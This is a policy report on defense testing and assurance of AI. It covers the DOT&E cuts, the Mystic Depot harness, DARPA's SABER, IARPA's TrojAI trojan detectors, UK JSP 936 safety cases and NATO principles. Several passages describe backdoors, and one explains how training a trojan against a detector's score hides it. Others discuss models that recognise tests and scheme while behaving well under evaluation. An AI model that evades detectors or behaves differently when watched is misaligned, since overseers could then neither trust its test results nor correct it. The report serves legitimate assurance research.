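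On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian positions from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The memo also ended contractor support within seven days and removed all but one of the office's senior executive posts. Hegseth wrote that a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of good equipment, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). He expected to save $300 million a year, or about $3 million for each position cut, so most of the savings would have to come from elsewhere, presumably the contractors.

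GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, examined the effects. DOT&E had recovered to 45 positions by January 2026. The number of programs it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and others because DOT&E decided they no longer needed oversight.

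Each person has more to do, even with the shorter list. The office had about 2.1 programs for each civilian position before the cut, 5.8 just after it and 3.8 in January 2026. These ratios are rough, since some of the positions are administrative. The staff who assess individual programs told GAO that they had received more programs, or programs in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons with undocumented problems were now more likely to reach troops. A halt to one support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

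GAO presented evidence of risk but did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the smaller office had missed. The cuts were also uneven. The cyber assessment group, whose skills are useful for testing attacks on AI systems, went from ten positions to five but was back to nine by January. However, the office closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Emerging technologies presumably included AI, and DOT&E's manual on testing AI was less than six months old when the cut came.

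In fiscal 2024, the office received $10.6 million to oversee more programs on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track that lets the armed services skip some of the usual steps. By February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programs. Military Times does not report how the office spent the money or how many fast-track programs it covered before, so the money may have had some effect that the cuts later undid. DOT&E's staff worried that the services could use the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires.

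Congress asked for its own report on how the reorganization had affected testing, due within 60 days of the 2026 spending law. DOT&E had not delivered it by May 2026.

### Mystic Depot and SABER

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to build the kind of evaluation harness that the Acquisition Innovation Research Center had said needed more research. The project, called Mystic Depot, would test any company's AI system against the government's own criteria. It would work on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks, including computers with no outside connection, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026). Companies had 13 days to respond.

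The request covers much of what the guidance recommends. The harness should simulate bad network connections, attack models automatically with hostile prompts and test new versions as they come out. It should also compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. For example, if mechanics answered 95% of questions correctly, the chatbot 94% and mechanics with the chatbot 92%, the unit would be better off without the chatbot, but a test of the model alone would not show this. ExecutiveGov adds that the benchmarks should use open models as a baseline and distinguish good systems from mediocre ones.

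The benchmarks also need "gaming resistance". Gaming a test usually means that a company trains its model on the test questions or very similar ones, and keeping the questions secret is a good defense against that. But a model could still recognize that it is being tested. The harness could make this easier, because officials want results that anyone can reproduce. That means running each model in the same controlled setting, which a model might learn to distinguish from a soldier's ordinary session. This is why DARPA's AI Forge calls for tests that change conditions suddenly. A harness could vary conditions and still produce reproducible results by recording every random change it makes, so that testers can repeat the run.

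DARPA's SABER program (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) aims to build a red team that can attack the AI in military ground vehicles and aircraft under realistic conditions, so that the Pentagon learns what an enemy could do and how to defend against it. Researchers have shown in laboratories that poisoned data and printed patterns can fool AI systems, but it is much less clear how well such attacks work on a moving vehicle in bad weather with a crew that can intervene.

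Such a red team could also check the testing process itself by planting a trojan in one of several copies of the maintenance chatbot, sending all the copies through the normal process and seeing whether anyone noticed. This would show whether the guidance catches hidden behavior, at least when an attacker put it there. It would show less about scheming, because researchers disagree about whether planted trojans resemble it. AI Quantified, DARPA's work on predicting how models will perform, could eventually give the testers a better idea of what a good score means.

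### The argument over speed

Officials have a serious case for moving faster. The Pentagon expected 79 of its major weapons programs to take an average of about 12 years to deliver anything usable, according to GAO's 2025 report. Delays are also dangerous, since troops fight with older equipment in the meantime. When Hegseth announced an overhaul of weapons buying in November 2025, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His memo on the overhaul called for less test oversight.

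The case is stronger for language models than for ships. If a developer replaces its model every four months and a full test takes six, each model will be out of date by the time it is approved. Staff without an approved chatbot may also paste sensitive information into a public one, a risk that Task Force Lima gave as a reason to expand the Pentagon's own secure chatbots. In January 2026 Hegseth set a goal of having new commercial models in use within 30 days of public release.

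Critics answer that generative AI also needs more testing than most systems. An article in War on the Rocks argues that these models perform many tasks and change constantly, so testing one once is not enough to rely on it. It cites HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to 27% to 85% of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but the range is so wide that a model's record on one task is a poor guide to its performance on another. The article also warns that fluent, precise answers encourage people to defer to a machine, a problem that only tests with human users can measure.

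Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told DefenseScoop (*Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*) that proper testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon took with its four frontier contracts. She linked this haste to the cut to DOT&E. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues that the public knows too little about the AI systems the military adopts to judge whether they are safe.

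GAO's 2025 report supports part of each case. It found that programs often blame testing for delays when the tests only exposed plans that were unrealistic from the start. It recommended that testers join earlier and test in short, repeated cycles, which would save time without removing the check. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

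Automated testing could reduce the conflict further. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes making benchmarks a permanent part of the Pentagon's test process, and Mystic Depot could run them overnight on each new model. Overnight benchmarks would fit a 30-day deadline for simple office chatbots, but they would be a poor substitute for field-testing a system that recommends targets, because most of the danger there comes from how people use the system when they are tired.

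People still have to decide what to do when a model scores badly on a harness. The office that wants to deploy the model has an incentive to explain the score away. DOT&E has no product to deliver, and it reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. In June 2026, GAO raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee fast-track programs, but it made no formal recommendations. Such a law might still not cover the maintenance chatbot if the unit bought it as a subscription.

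## Who does the research and what gets published

DOT&E is only one source of expertise on testing military AI. The Pentagon and IARPA also rely on a small group of laboratories that work mostly for the government, including three of the four organizations that tested TrojAI's detectors. Alignment researchers can use what these laboratories learn only if the agencies allow its release, and most of the rules on release predate language models.

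### Why agencies use these laboratories as testers

An agency can sponsor a federally funded research center when neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors could do the work as well. The United States had 41 of these centers in February 2026, including 16 sponsored by the Energy Department and 10 by the Defense Department, according to *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a report for Congress (Gallo, 2026). The idea dates from the Second World War, when the government's pay and hiring rules made it hard to recruit the scientists it needed. Outside organizations run the centers under contract, so the centers can hire more freely. In fiscal 2024 they did over $31 billion of federally funded research and development, about 17% of the total.

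A center's staff may see material that an ordinary contractor may not, including companies' trade secrets. In return, the center must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use its access to compete with companies for federal research contracts. If the Army needed to inspect the weights of three companies' maintenance chatbots to compare them, the companies would not give their weights to a rival, but they might give them to a laboratory that sells no chatbots.

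That makes a center neutral among vendors, but it still depends on the sponsoring agency, which pays for the work, approves each project and reviews the center every five years. DOT&E can report unfavorable findings to Congress, whereas a center normally reports to the office that hired it.

A center's contract runs for up to five years, and the agency can renew it repeatedly without competition. One Energy Department laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964. The long relationship gives staff time to learn an agency's problems, but contractors complain that they could do much of the work. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, concluded that companies could by then provide most of the technical services, though it still saw good reasons to use the centers, such as avoiding conflicts of interest. GAO found in 2022 that the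 Pentagon office overseeing the centers did not receive yearly information on their performance.

Congress caps the staff time the Pentagon can use at its research centers. DoD's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* gives a ceiling of 6,053 staff-years, with 1,148 for centers that study policy and 4,905 for the five that do engineering and laboratory research. Requests far exceed the ceiling, so a new AI assurance team of 49 people would take 1% of the engineering and laboratory time away from other work. The cap does not cover work for other agencies, which may make it easier for a Pentagon center to work for IARPA.

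Starting a new center is even harder. Every defense spending law since 1993 has forbidden the Pentagon to do so, as Gallo explains. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Limitation on the creation of new FFRDC's* would also require the Pentagon to report to Congress before spending money on one. New groups working on AI assurance therefore tend to start inside existing laboratories.

The Pentagon also sponsors 15 university-affiliated research centers, which DoD describes as "honest brokers". They have similar long-term relationships with their sponsors but belong to universities, must include education in their mission and have more freedom to compete for other contracts. The staff cap does not apply to them. One of these centers is the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which the Navy has sponsored since 1942.

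### What the laboratories have built

MITRE, a nonprofit, runs several federally funded centers, including one for the Pentagon. Its best-known product in this field is ATLAS, a free public catalog of ways to attack AI systems, with case studies. A team testing the maintenance chatbot could use it as a checklist, since it covers poisoned training data. It would help less with a model that had learned the wrong goal without an attacker's interference.

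The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University opened its Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023. The center concentrates on autonomous systems and has produced a guidebook on developing and testing autonomous weapons. One simple way to measure calibrated trust is to compare how often operators accept a system's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. Operators who accept 90% of the good advice and 85% of the bad are mostly agreeing with whatever the machine recommends. A scheming model would benefit from operators like that, so measuring trust matters for alignment even though the center's main concern is weapons.

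MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory, which the Pentagon founded in 1951. The lab's Responsible AI Toolbox is free software for testing how well a model withstands small changes to its inputs and training it to withstand them better. Like most tools from DARPA's GARD program, it deals with altered inputs, not hidden aims.

The Applied Physics Laboratory wrote software for TrojAI that plants trojans in models by generating poisoned data and training the models on it. Researchers can use it to make test cases with known answers. Of the products described here, it is closest to how alignment researchers build model organisms.

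The Energy Department's Sandia National Laboratories works mainly on nuclear weapons. The United States stopped test explosions in 1992, so Sandia's engineers need to know how far they can trust simulations. Sandia's Dakota, a free program that predates the current AI work, varies a simulation's inputs to find which ones affect the result most. The method also applies to AI, though Dakota is not an AI assurance product. TrojAI's testers did a similar analysis of trojan detectors and found that many were extremely sensitive to how the suspect models had been trained.

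### How they shared TrojAI

IARPA's final report on TrojAI, by Reese and colleagues, lists 36 people on the program's four test teams: 12 from the Applied Physics Laboratory, 11 from NIST, seven from Sandia and six from the Software Engineering Institute.

NIST ran the shared test system. A team packed its detector into a container, a single file with all the software the detector needed, and uploaded it. NIST's system checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied each one to an isolated virtual machine with no network connection, ran the detector on models the team had never seen, and put the score on the public leaderboard. Only the submitting team received the detailed logs.

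NIST kept the hidden models and ran the teams' detectors itself, in isolation. IARPA wanted detectors that worked automatically, and researchers who had the models could have examined them by hand. Sending out the models would have been easier for the teams, whose code tended to break when it ran unattended. The isolation also protected NIST, which was running outsiders' code on government computers. Each team had to name a contact at its institution in case its code did something suspicious.

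Keeping the roles separate also helped the testers find out how badly some detectors did on unreliable trojans. NIST had trained the models and other teams had written the detectors, so the Software Engineering Institute, which ran the test, had little reason to protect either.

Its researchers also tried their own method, FEUD, in a public contest in 2024. The organizers had planted 16 trojans in one image classifier, and competitors had to produce pictures that would help people recognize the triggers. FEUD worked backward from the classifier to a rough trigger, wrote a caption for it and then used an image generator to make it look more natural. The organizers showed the results to 100 people, who chose among eight possible triggers. On the 12 trojans for which Reese and colleagues give results, an average of 45% chose correctly, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But the rate was 92% for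 a clownfish patch and 3% for an apple, so an auditor could not rely on the pictures. The caption for the apple described someone holding a blue and green object.

### Layoffs and cuts

In April 2025 MITRE announced that it would lay off 442 people in Virginia, after the Trump administration had announced more than $28 million in cuts to its contracts (JoJack, 2025, *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees after DOGE cuts*). MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, gave a broader explanation in an interview in Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* (2025). He said that some of the jobs were in consulting work that MITRE had drifted into, and that it was already returning to running its research centers and doing "hard engineering". Neither explanation shows that MITRE lost people who worked on AI assurance, and such work might even have gained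 if Peters carried out his plan.

Peraton, one of TrojAI's four lead performers, laid off 123 people in Maryland at about the same time, but they worked on a NASA contract.

Research spending at federally funded centers held steady in fiscal 2025, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*, though the part paid for by the Department of Homeland Security fell by 22%. These totals cover fields from astronomy to cancer research, so a large change in a field as small as AI assurance might not show up in them.

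The clearest loss was at DOT&E, which closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies in the 2025 cuts. In 2024 the directorate had sponsored a study by Virginia Tech researchers, *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (Freeman and Kerr, 2024). The work included a guide to good practice in testing machine learning and a tool for examining how well a dataset covers the conditions a system will meet. As far as anyone has reported, the researchers kept their jobs, but they lost the office that had requested the work and could have used it.

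### What decides whether work is published

U.S. policy on publishing this work starts from a directive that President Reagan signed in 1985. Under it, fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires secrecy, the government should classify the work. Fundamental research means basic and applied research whose results scientists would ordinarily publish. The Pentagon normally treats basic research, and applied research on a university campus, as fundamental, so a university team that invents a trojan detector can usually publish it.

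Publication rules become stricter as the work gets closer to a real system. The Pentagon puts one of six distribution statements on its technical documents to specify who may receive them.

- Statement A: anyone.
- Statement B: US government agencies.
- Statement C: US government agencies and their contractors.
- Statement D: the Defense Department and its US contractors.
- Statement E: the Defense Department only.
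- Statement F: only people whom the responsible office approves.

An office that restricts a document under distribution statement B, C, D or E has to give a reason. Two of the standard reasons are that the document contains test results or that it describes vulnerabilities, and a good report on an AI system's faults would probably do both.

Much of this restricted material is also controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which a law, regulation or government policy requires agencies to protect. Classification, the strictest control, applies when release could damage national security, and the level (confidential, secret or top secret) depends on how serious the damage would be.

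Contractors usually need the Pentagon's permission to release unclassified information from a project, unless the work counts as fundamental research. This process is called prepublication review. People who have held security clearances may also have to submit writing about their work, even after they leave the job. A reviewer can ask for changes or refuse permission.

Suppose the Software Engineering Institute develops a scanner and tries it on the maintenance chatbot whose trojan gives one squadron a wrong torque setting. The institute could probably publish the scanner's method under Statement A. The finding about the squadron would be vulnerability information, so the Pentagon might give the report Statement D or classify it. An alignment researcher at a university could then learn how the scanner works but not whether it found a trojan in a system that soldiers use, which is the more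 valuable evidence.

### Open and closed work

TrojAI was unusually open for an intelligence program. IARPA put the leaderboard, training models and final report online, and NIST published the code of its test system. To enter the official test, detectors also had to meet a software standard that required them to be able to learn from a new set of models, so others could reuse them after the contest.

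NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) contains models that the testers trained but left out of the official set, some because the trojan did not work reliably enough. NIST warns that they "should not be considered high quality". But they could be more useful to alignment researchers than the official models, because misalignment that arises in training might also be unreliable.

DARPA has also released a good deal of code, including the Armory test bed from GARD and the tools from Assured Autonomy. AI Forge requires most of its teams to use open-source licenses. Work for the Pentagon's test office can be public when it concerns methods, as with Freeman and Kerr's study, which carries Statement A.

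Results on particular systems are much harder to get. For fiscal 2021, DOT&E produced a controlled edition of its annual report with details that it left out of the public one. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Sandia, tested in a classified setting whether an Anthropic model would reveal information that could help someone make a nuclear weapon. The public knows that the tests took place, but not what the testers asked or how often the model gave a dangerous answer. A strong reason for this secrecy is that a would-be bomb maker could learn something from the questions themselves.

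### Should detectors stay secret?

An attacker who knows how a detector works can train a trojan to avoid it. In Khilar's experiment with weight analysis, a training penalty on the detector's score hid the trigger without weakening the trojan. Publishing a detector's failures may also help attackers. For example, TrojAI's testers reported that linear probes do worse when the hidden phrase can come anywhere after the trigger, and an attacker could design a trojan to work that way.

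But a secret detector is safe only while it stays secret, and the agency may not know when that ends. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojans from attackers who don't know how it works and 20% from those who do. If q is the chance that an attacker has found out, it catches

0.9 × (1 − q) + 0.2 × q

of all trojans, or 69% if q is 0.3. If the agency publishes the method, every attacker can find out, and the rate falls to 20% unless other researchers improve the detector. With these invented numbers, an agency that cares only about its own systems should keep the method secret.

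The answer can change if other people's systems count too. Suppose the agency checks one in 20 of the models at risk, and everyone else has no detector. The secret method then catches 69% of the trojans in the models the agency checks, or about 3.5% of all trojans. If everyone used the published method, it would catch 20%, even if nobody improved it. IARPA's report describes public data and models from outside suppliers as a weakness for both government and business, which is an argument for protecting more than the agencies' own systems.

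Unpublished detectors are also harder to check, mainly because fewer people can test them. TrojAI's detectors often overfitted to a particular round, and a developer who tests a detector only on models like those it was trained on will not notice this. Publication lets outsiders look for such faults. Secrecy does not prevent independent testing, however. The Software Engineering Institute found the problem with unreliable trojans from inside the program, and a classified program could have set up the same kind of test.

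TrojAI published its training models but kept the test models on NIST's computers until the teams had submitted their detectors. This resembles a rule in cryptography that Auguste Kerckhoffs set out in 1883: a cipher should remain safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Developers might similarly publish a detector but keep some of its settings secret, such as the clean models it uses for comparison. It is unclear whether that would stop an attacker who trains against several likely settings at once.

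The case for secrecy is weaker for misalignment, because no attacker is designing the model's behavior to get past a detector. If a model learned to scheme in ordinary training, publishing a detection method would not usually make the scheming harder to find, but there are two exceptions. Language models learn from public text, including papers about detectors, so a capable scheming model might know how people would try to detect it. And if developers used a published detector's score as a training signal, they could teach the model to pass the detector without removing the scheming. Keeping some test cases private would help with both problems, and the method could still be public.

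### How much reaches outside researchers

Nobody publishes the share of defense-funded assurance work that becomes public. The defense secretary must report to Congress each year on the money and staff time that each federally funded center used, according to a copy of the law on CustomsMobile. The law requires totals by center, not by subject, so an outsider cannot work out how much went to AI assurance or how much of that led to a publication.

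The best evidence from a single program comes from TrojAI. Reese and colleagues list 127 publications, 70 of them dated 2023 or 2024. That is a lot of open research, but some of it isn't about trojans, including papers on the causes of self-driving car accidents, summarizing computer code, and tracing which AI model made an image.

IARPA claims in its report that TrojAI's data sets have become a standard in AI safety research, but it also acknowledges that the program had less contact with outside researchers than its managers wanted. The studies described earlier suggest that outside researchers use TrojAI's methods more than its models. Microsoft's researchers compared their scanner with BAIT, which came out of TrojAI, but they poisoned most of their test models themselves. Hughes and colleagues also built their own models instead of using TrojAI's, as did Sheshadri and colleagues.

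One likely reason is that the contests are out of date. The last rounds were in 2024, and Reese and colleagues list reasoning models, AI agents and language models with more than seven billion parameters among the areas that TrojAI did not cover adequately. Alignment researchers need those to study scheming. Borrowing has also gone in the other direction. TrojAI's testers studied a poisoned language model from a contest at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, to see how much attention it paid to its trigger.

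## AI assurance in the UK Ministry of Defence and NATO

Britain has made one set of AI rules compulsory across its Ministry of Defence, whereas most of the Pentagon's guidance on testing AI is optional. NATO has agreed on principles and leaves its members to apply them. Neither Britain nor NATO has rules for a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it.

### Who signs for the risk in Britain

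The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936 (for Joint Service Publication), covers AI in everything from weapons to personnel software. Staff have to follow instructions that use the word "must", and those that use "should" are good practice to follow where possible. Low-risk common office tools are exempt.

A project team begins by rating the system's ethical risk, which covers almost any harm to people. If the risk is minor or moderate, the organization running the project, such as the Army, can approve it. Major risks go to a body that oversees the whole ministry, and the most serious go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

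The rating measures the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, assuming they work. Suppose a British unit wanted the maintenance chatbot from the earlier example. The team might rate a wrong torque setting as a major risk, then lower it to moderate because tests and the mechanics' checks should catch most errors. If the tests cannot find a trojan, the actual risk is still major, but the lower rating has allowed a more junior official to approve it.

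The team must also keep training, testing and verification data separate, and a different group uses the verification data to check the finished model. The team must document where the data came from, to make sure no adversary has planted a weakness in it. It must show that the system behaves safely on inputs outside the conditions it was designed for, and keep monitoring it in service. Before an existing model is reused, the official who owns the risk must have enough information about its known errors and limits.

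Few buyers of a commercial language model could meet the rule on data, because developers train these models on huge amounts of internet data. The ministry lets a team depart from a requirement if it assesses and manages the added risk, and the cover note calls the rules "the aiming point or ideal end state". The ministry also forbids the use of AI where too much uncertainty would remain after every check. JSP 936 sets no threshold for acceptable uncertainty, so officials have to judge it case by case.

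Each of 17 defense organizations has a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure the right procedures exist but does not test or certify AI systems. The organizations' boards must send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement backed by evidence that auditors could check. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a public summary of the first statements, describes the work as being at "a formative stage". The summary gives no count of the systems that teams assessed or rejected, so the public can't tell whether the rules have stopped anything.

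All the statements identified a shortage of qualified staff as the biggest problem. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that the duty to monitor AI in service has not yet been turned into concrete contract terms. Unless a contract requires the supplier to hand over performance data, the ministry may have little to monitor.

The practical guidance is harder to examine than the rules. Part 2 of JSP 936, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, was not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for users of a set of AI ethics cards made with the ministry's help. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has since published a handbook for people who build or supply military AI, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. A June 2026 paper by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow, listed by the research aggregator Pulse Augur, reviews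 the requirements and the practical challenges of applying them.

### Building a safety case for a neural network

The ministry's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) published *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), an introductory guide that the ministry still refers its staff to. The ministry wants assurance evidence arranged into a logical argument, as engineers do in a safety case.

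A safety case is an argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. For decades, British defense engineers have written safety cases for conventional equipment, and JSP 936 requires teams to include the risks that AI adds. Suppose the Army wants a driverless truck to carry supplies around a base, using a neural network to spot people on the road. The main claim is that the truck is acceptably safe on that base's roads, in daylight, at up to 20 kilometers an hour. The team then has to support four smaller claims.

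1. The requirement is strict enough. Suppose people step in front of the trucks 1,000 times a year and the Army will accept one collision in ten years, or one in 10,000 encounters. A separate laser sensor stops the truck 99% of the time. If the laser and the network fail independently, the network may miss one person in 100, because 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
2. The training data are suitable. JSP 936 lists four properties: the data should be relevant to the task, complete, balanced and accurate. It takes these from a 2021 paper that Rob Ashmore of Dstl wrote with two University of York researchers. To balance the data, the team might add extra pictures of people lying down, who are rare on real roads but whom the truck must not miss.
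3. The network meets the requirement. The verification group tests it in 300 new encounters, and it misses nobody. A network that missed 1% of people would do that well only 0.99^300 of the time, or about 5%.
4. The truck stays within the conditions that the team tested. The evidence might be a light sensor that stops the truck at dusk, and records showing that it works.

Writing the argument down gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge. The first claim assumes that the laser and the network fail independently, but dust could blind both, and testing the network alone would not reveal this. If dust blinded both in one encounter out of 1,000, the collision rate would be about 11 times the target, or roughly one collision a year.

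Reviewers may still disagree about whether a case is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), a report from a German project, found that auditors lacked objective criteria for accepting a case. It also describes a compromise that lets suppliers keep the details of their part of the case confidential. This protects trade secrets, but it would hide the network's data and weights, where a trojan would be, from the truck's maker.

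The argument also has a natural place for a trojan detector. Suppose the network came from a public website and the team thinks there is a 2% chance that someone poisoned it. A detector that catches 88% of trojans, and never flags a clean model, finds nothing. The chance of a trojan falls to

(0.02 × 0.12) / (0.02 × 0.12 + 0.98) ≈ 0.24%,

or about one in 400. The 88% is the rate Microsoft's scanner achieved on one kind of poisoned language model, with no attacker trying to evade it.

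A language model that planned the truck's routes might scheme, which a network that only spots people cannot do. The language model's safety case would therefore also need to claim that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. Nobody can do the same calculation for this claim, because nobody knows what share of scheming models any detector catches. The team would have to limit what the model can do, for example by keeping the laser sensor outside its control.

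### Britain's two AI laboratories

Britain also pays for research on AI security through the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership of government, companies and universities. The government launched it at a NATO conference in November 2024. Its partners include Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, according to LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth*. In *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security for UK national security*, Plexal, the company that manages LASR's work with industry, says the laboratory's mission covers risks "to and from AI".

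LASR's closest work to TrojAI is on supply chains. Its *Research powering real-world secure AI deployment* warns that models trained by others can bring in hidden risks. LASR invited applications on this subject in March 2026 and closed the call in July, but it does not appear to have announced any results. Its other two subjects are the security of AI agents and of the computers and networks that AI runs on.

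The AI Security Institute is a civilian body in the government's science department. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it and told it to concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It would no longer deal with bias or free speech. The institute lists Dstl and LASR among its partners.

People who worry about misalignment had reason to fear that "security" would mean only protection against attackers. But UK AISI's list of publications, which runs to June 2026, includes entries on alignment, control, model transparency and safety cases dated after the change. This is good evidence that research on misalignment continued, though the list doesn't show whether it kept its share of the money and staff. British work on models that hide their aims therefore seems to have survived mainly in a civilian institute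 with partners in defense.

### NATO's principles and its missing standard

NATO's members agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021.

- Lawfulness: AI must comply with national and international law.
- Responsibility and accountability: people remain answerable for what it does.
- Explainability and traceability: the people concerned can understand the system and review how it came about.
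- Reliability: developers test it for well-defined uses.
- Governability: people can detect unintended behavior and switch the system off.
- Bias mitigation: developers take steps to reduce unintended bias.

Governability is the most relevant to misalignment, because it covers unintended behavior whether or not an enemy caused it. But people can only switch off a system for misbehaving if they notice the misbehavior.

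In October 2022 NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. Each member country nominates one person, who may come from government, a university, a company or a civil-society group. NATO asked the board for practical toolkits and a certification standard, and told it not to create unnecessary barriers to adopting AI quickly.

The certification standard was to be a process standard, which covers how a team builds and manages a system. For the driverless truck, an assessor would check whether the team had recorded where its training pictures came from and had assigned someone to investigate failures, but would not have to run the truck. A process standard could require a team to scan for trojans, but whether the team found any would depend on the scanner.

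The board started work on the standard on 7 February 2023 and planned to finish by the end of that year (NATO Allied Command Transformation, *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard*, 2023). In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence still described the standard as in development. As of late 2026 no version appears to be public, though NATO could have a restricted one. In August 2025 NATO approved a public framework on data quality, which is related but does not certify AI systems (NATO, 2025).

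NATO's plans for shared testing have also moved slowly. In its 2021 strategy, NATO said national AI test centers "could support" the alliance through DIANA, its program for new defense technology. In its revised strategy of July 2024, it promised parts of an alliance-wide testing network that would use DIANA's affiliated centers. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) pointed out that this was a much firmer commitment. But NATO admitted in 2024 that it needed to better understand which testers, safety bodies and certifiers existed. It does not appear to have published any results from testing AI at the centers.

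Meanwhile, NATO has put into service the Maven Smart System, which connects command systems and can use language models from companies such as Mistral and Meta. Staff tested it in exercises, and a NATO board gave it full security accreditation, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*. Security accreditation mainly concerns whether a system protects the information it handles, so an accredited system could still run a model with a trojan.

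### How the three approaches differ

The United States has the strongest legal check, because the law requires DOT&E to approve operational test plans for major weapons programs. JSP 936 is ministry policy, which the ministry can change without asking Parliament, but it covers systems that the American law does not. For example, a British commander who bought a maintenance chatbot would have to assess the risk and find someone to approve it. NATO's own projects will have to meet the certification standard once it exists, but member countries can choose whether to use it.

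American testers are also the most independent, even after the 2025 cuts, since DOT&E reports to Congress. Under JSP 936, the verification group works separately from the developers, but the organization that uses the AI submits the yearly statement to an official in the same ministry. The AI Security Institute is outside the ministry and tests advanced models, but it has no role in approvals under JSP 936. At NATO, project leaders assess their own compliance with the principles.

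The Pentagon and its allies check for ordinary faults in similar ways. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes that the Pentagon organize its evidence around explicit claims, much as a safety case does, and keep that evidence up to date after a system enters service. Britain's JSP 936 is more specific about trojans than CDAO's questions for test teams. It names data poisoning and requires teams to analyze the danger early. However, it doesn't require them to scan a model's weights or search for triggers, so a team could comply by checking data records alone.

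None of the three requires testers to check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. After an update, British testers must look for unwanted new behavior, which could catch a changed goal that shows in the model's behavior but not one that the model conceals. In the United States, DARPA has asked researchers for tests that a deceptive agent could not game. The UK Ministry of Defence promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due by November 2026. It could use that review to require evidence that a language model behaves the same way whether or not it sees signs of being tested.

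## How defense spending on AI assurance compares with civilian alignment funding

It is hard to find out how much defense agencies spend on AI assurance work such as scanning models for trojans, red-teaming chatbots and designing tests that a model cannot recognize as tests. Published budgets list costs for very few assurance programs, and the main federal table of AI research spending has no category for safety or alignment. Any ratio of defense assurance spending to civilian alignment funding is therefore very uncertain, but a few conclusions hold across the whole range of plausible ratios.

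### What the budget books reveal

ANSR, DARPA's program to combine neural networks with logical rules, is one of the few AI assurance programs with a published budget. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), citing DARPA's fiscal 2026 budget book, lists $9.6 million in fiscal 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and a request for $4 million in 2026. Including the request, the total is about $47 million over four years. Part of the drop in 2026 comes from DARPA moving the program to a different project in its budget, and Forecast International thinks ANSR was also nearly finished.

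Most other programs are funded through much larger budget lines. HigherGov, a company that tracks federal contracts and budgets, summarizes one of these lines in *Information & Communications Technology*. The line totaled $364.8 million in fiscal 2025. It paid for neuro-symbolic AI, measuring the abilities of generative AI and making battlefield AI more robust, work that matches ANSR, AI Quantified and SABER. It also paid for quantum computing, network defense and forecasts of the critical minerals market. If AI Quantified and SABER each cost as much as ANSR did that year, the three programs together cost $57 million, or about 16% of the line.

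HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* lists AI Forge in a $293.1 million budget line that also covers atomic clocks and research on healing wounds. The budget was released on 30 June 2025, shortly before the White House's AI Action Plan called for such a program, so the money may have been for an earlier version of the program.

For fiscal 2026 DARPA requested nothing under either line and moved many of the projects to new ones. One of the new lines, a request for $360.5 million, includes "AI assurance" in a list of subjects but gives no separate amount for it, according to HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*. Anyone tracking assurance spending through one of the old lines would see it disappear in 2026, even where the research continued.

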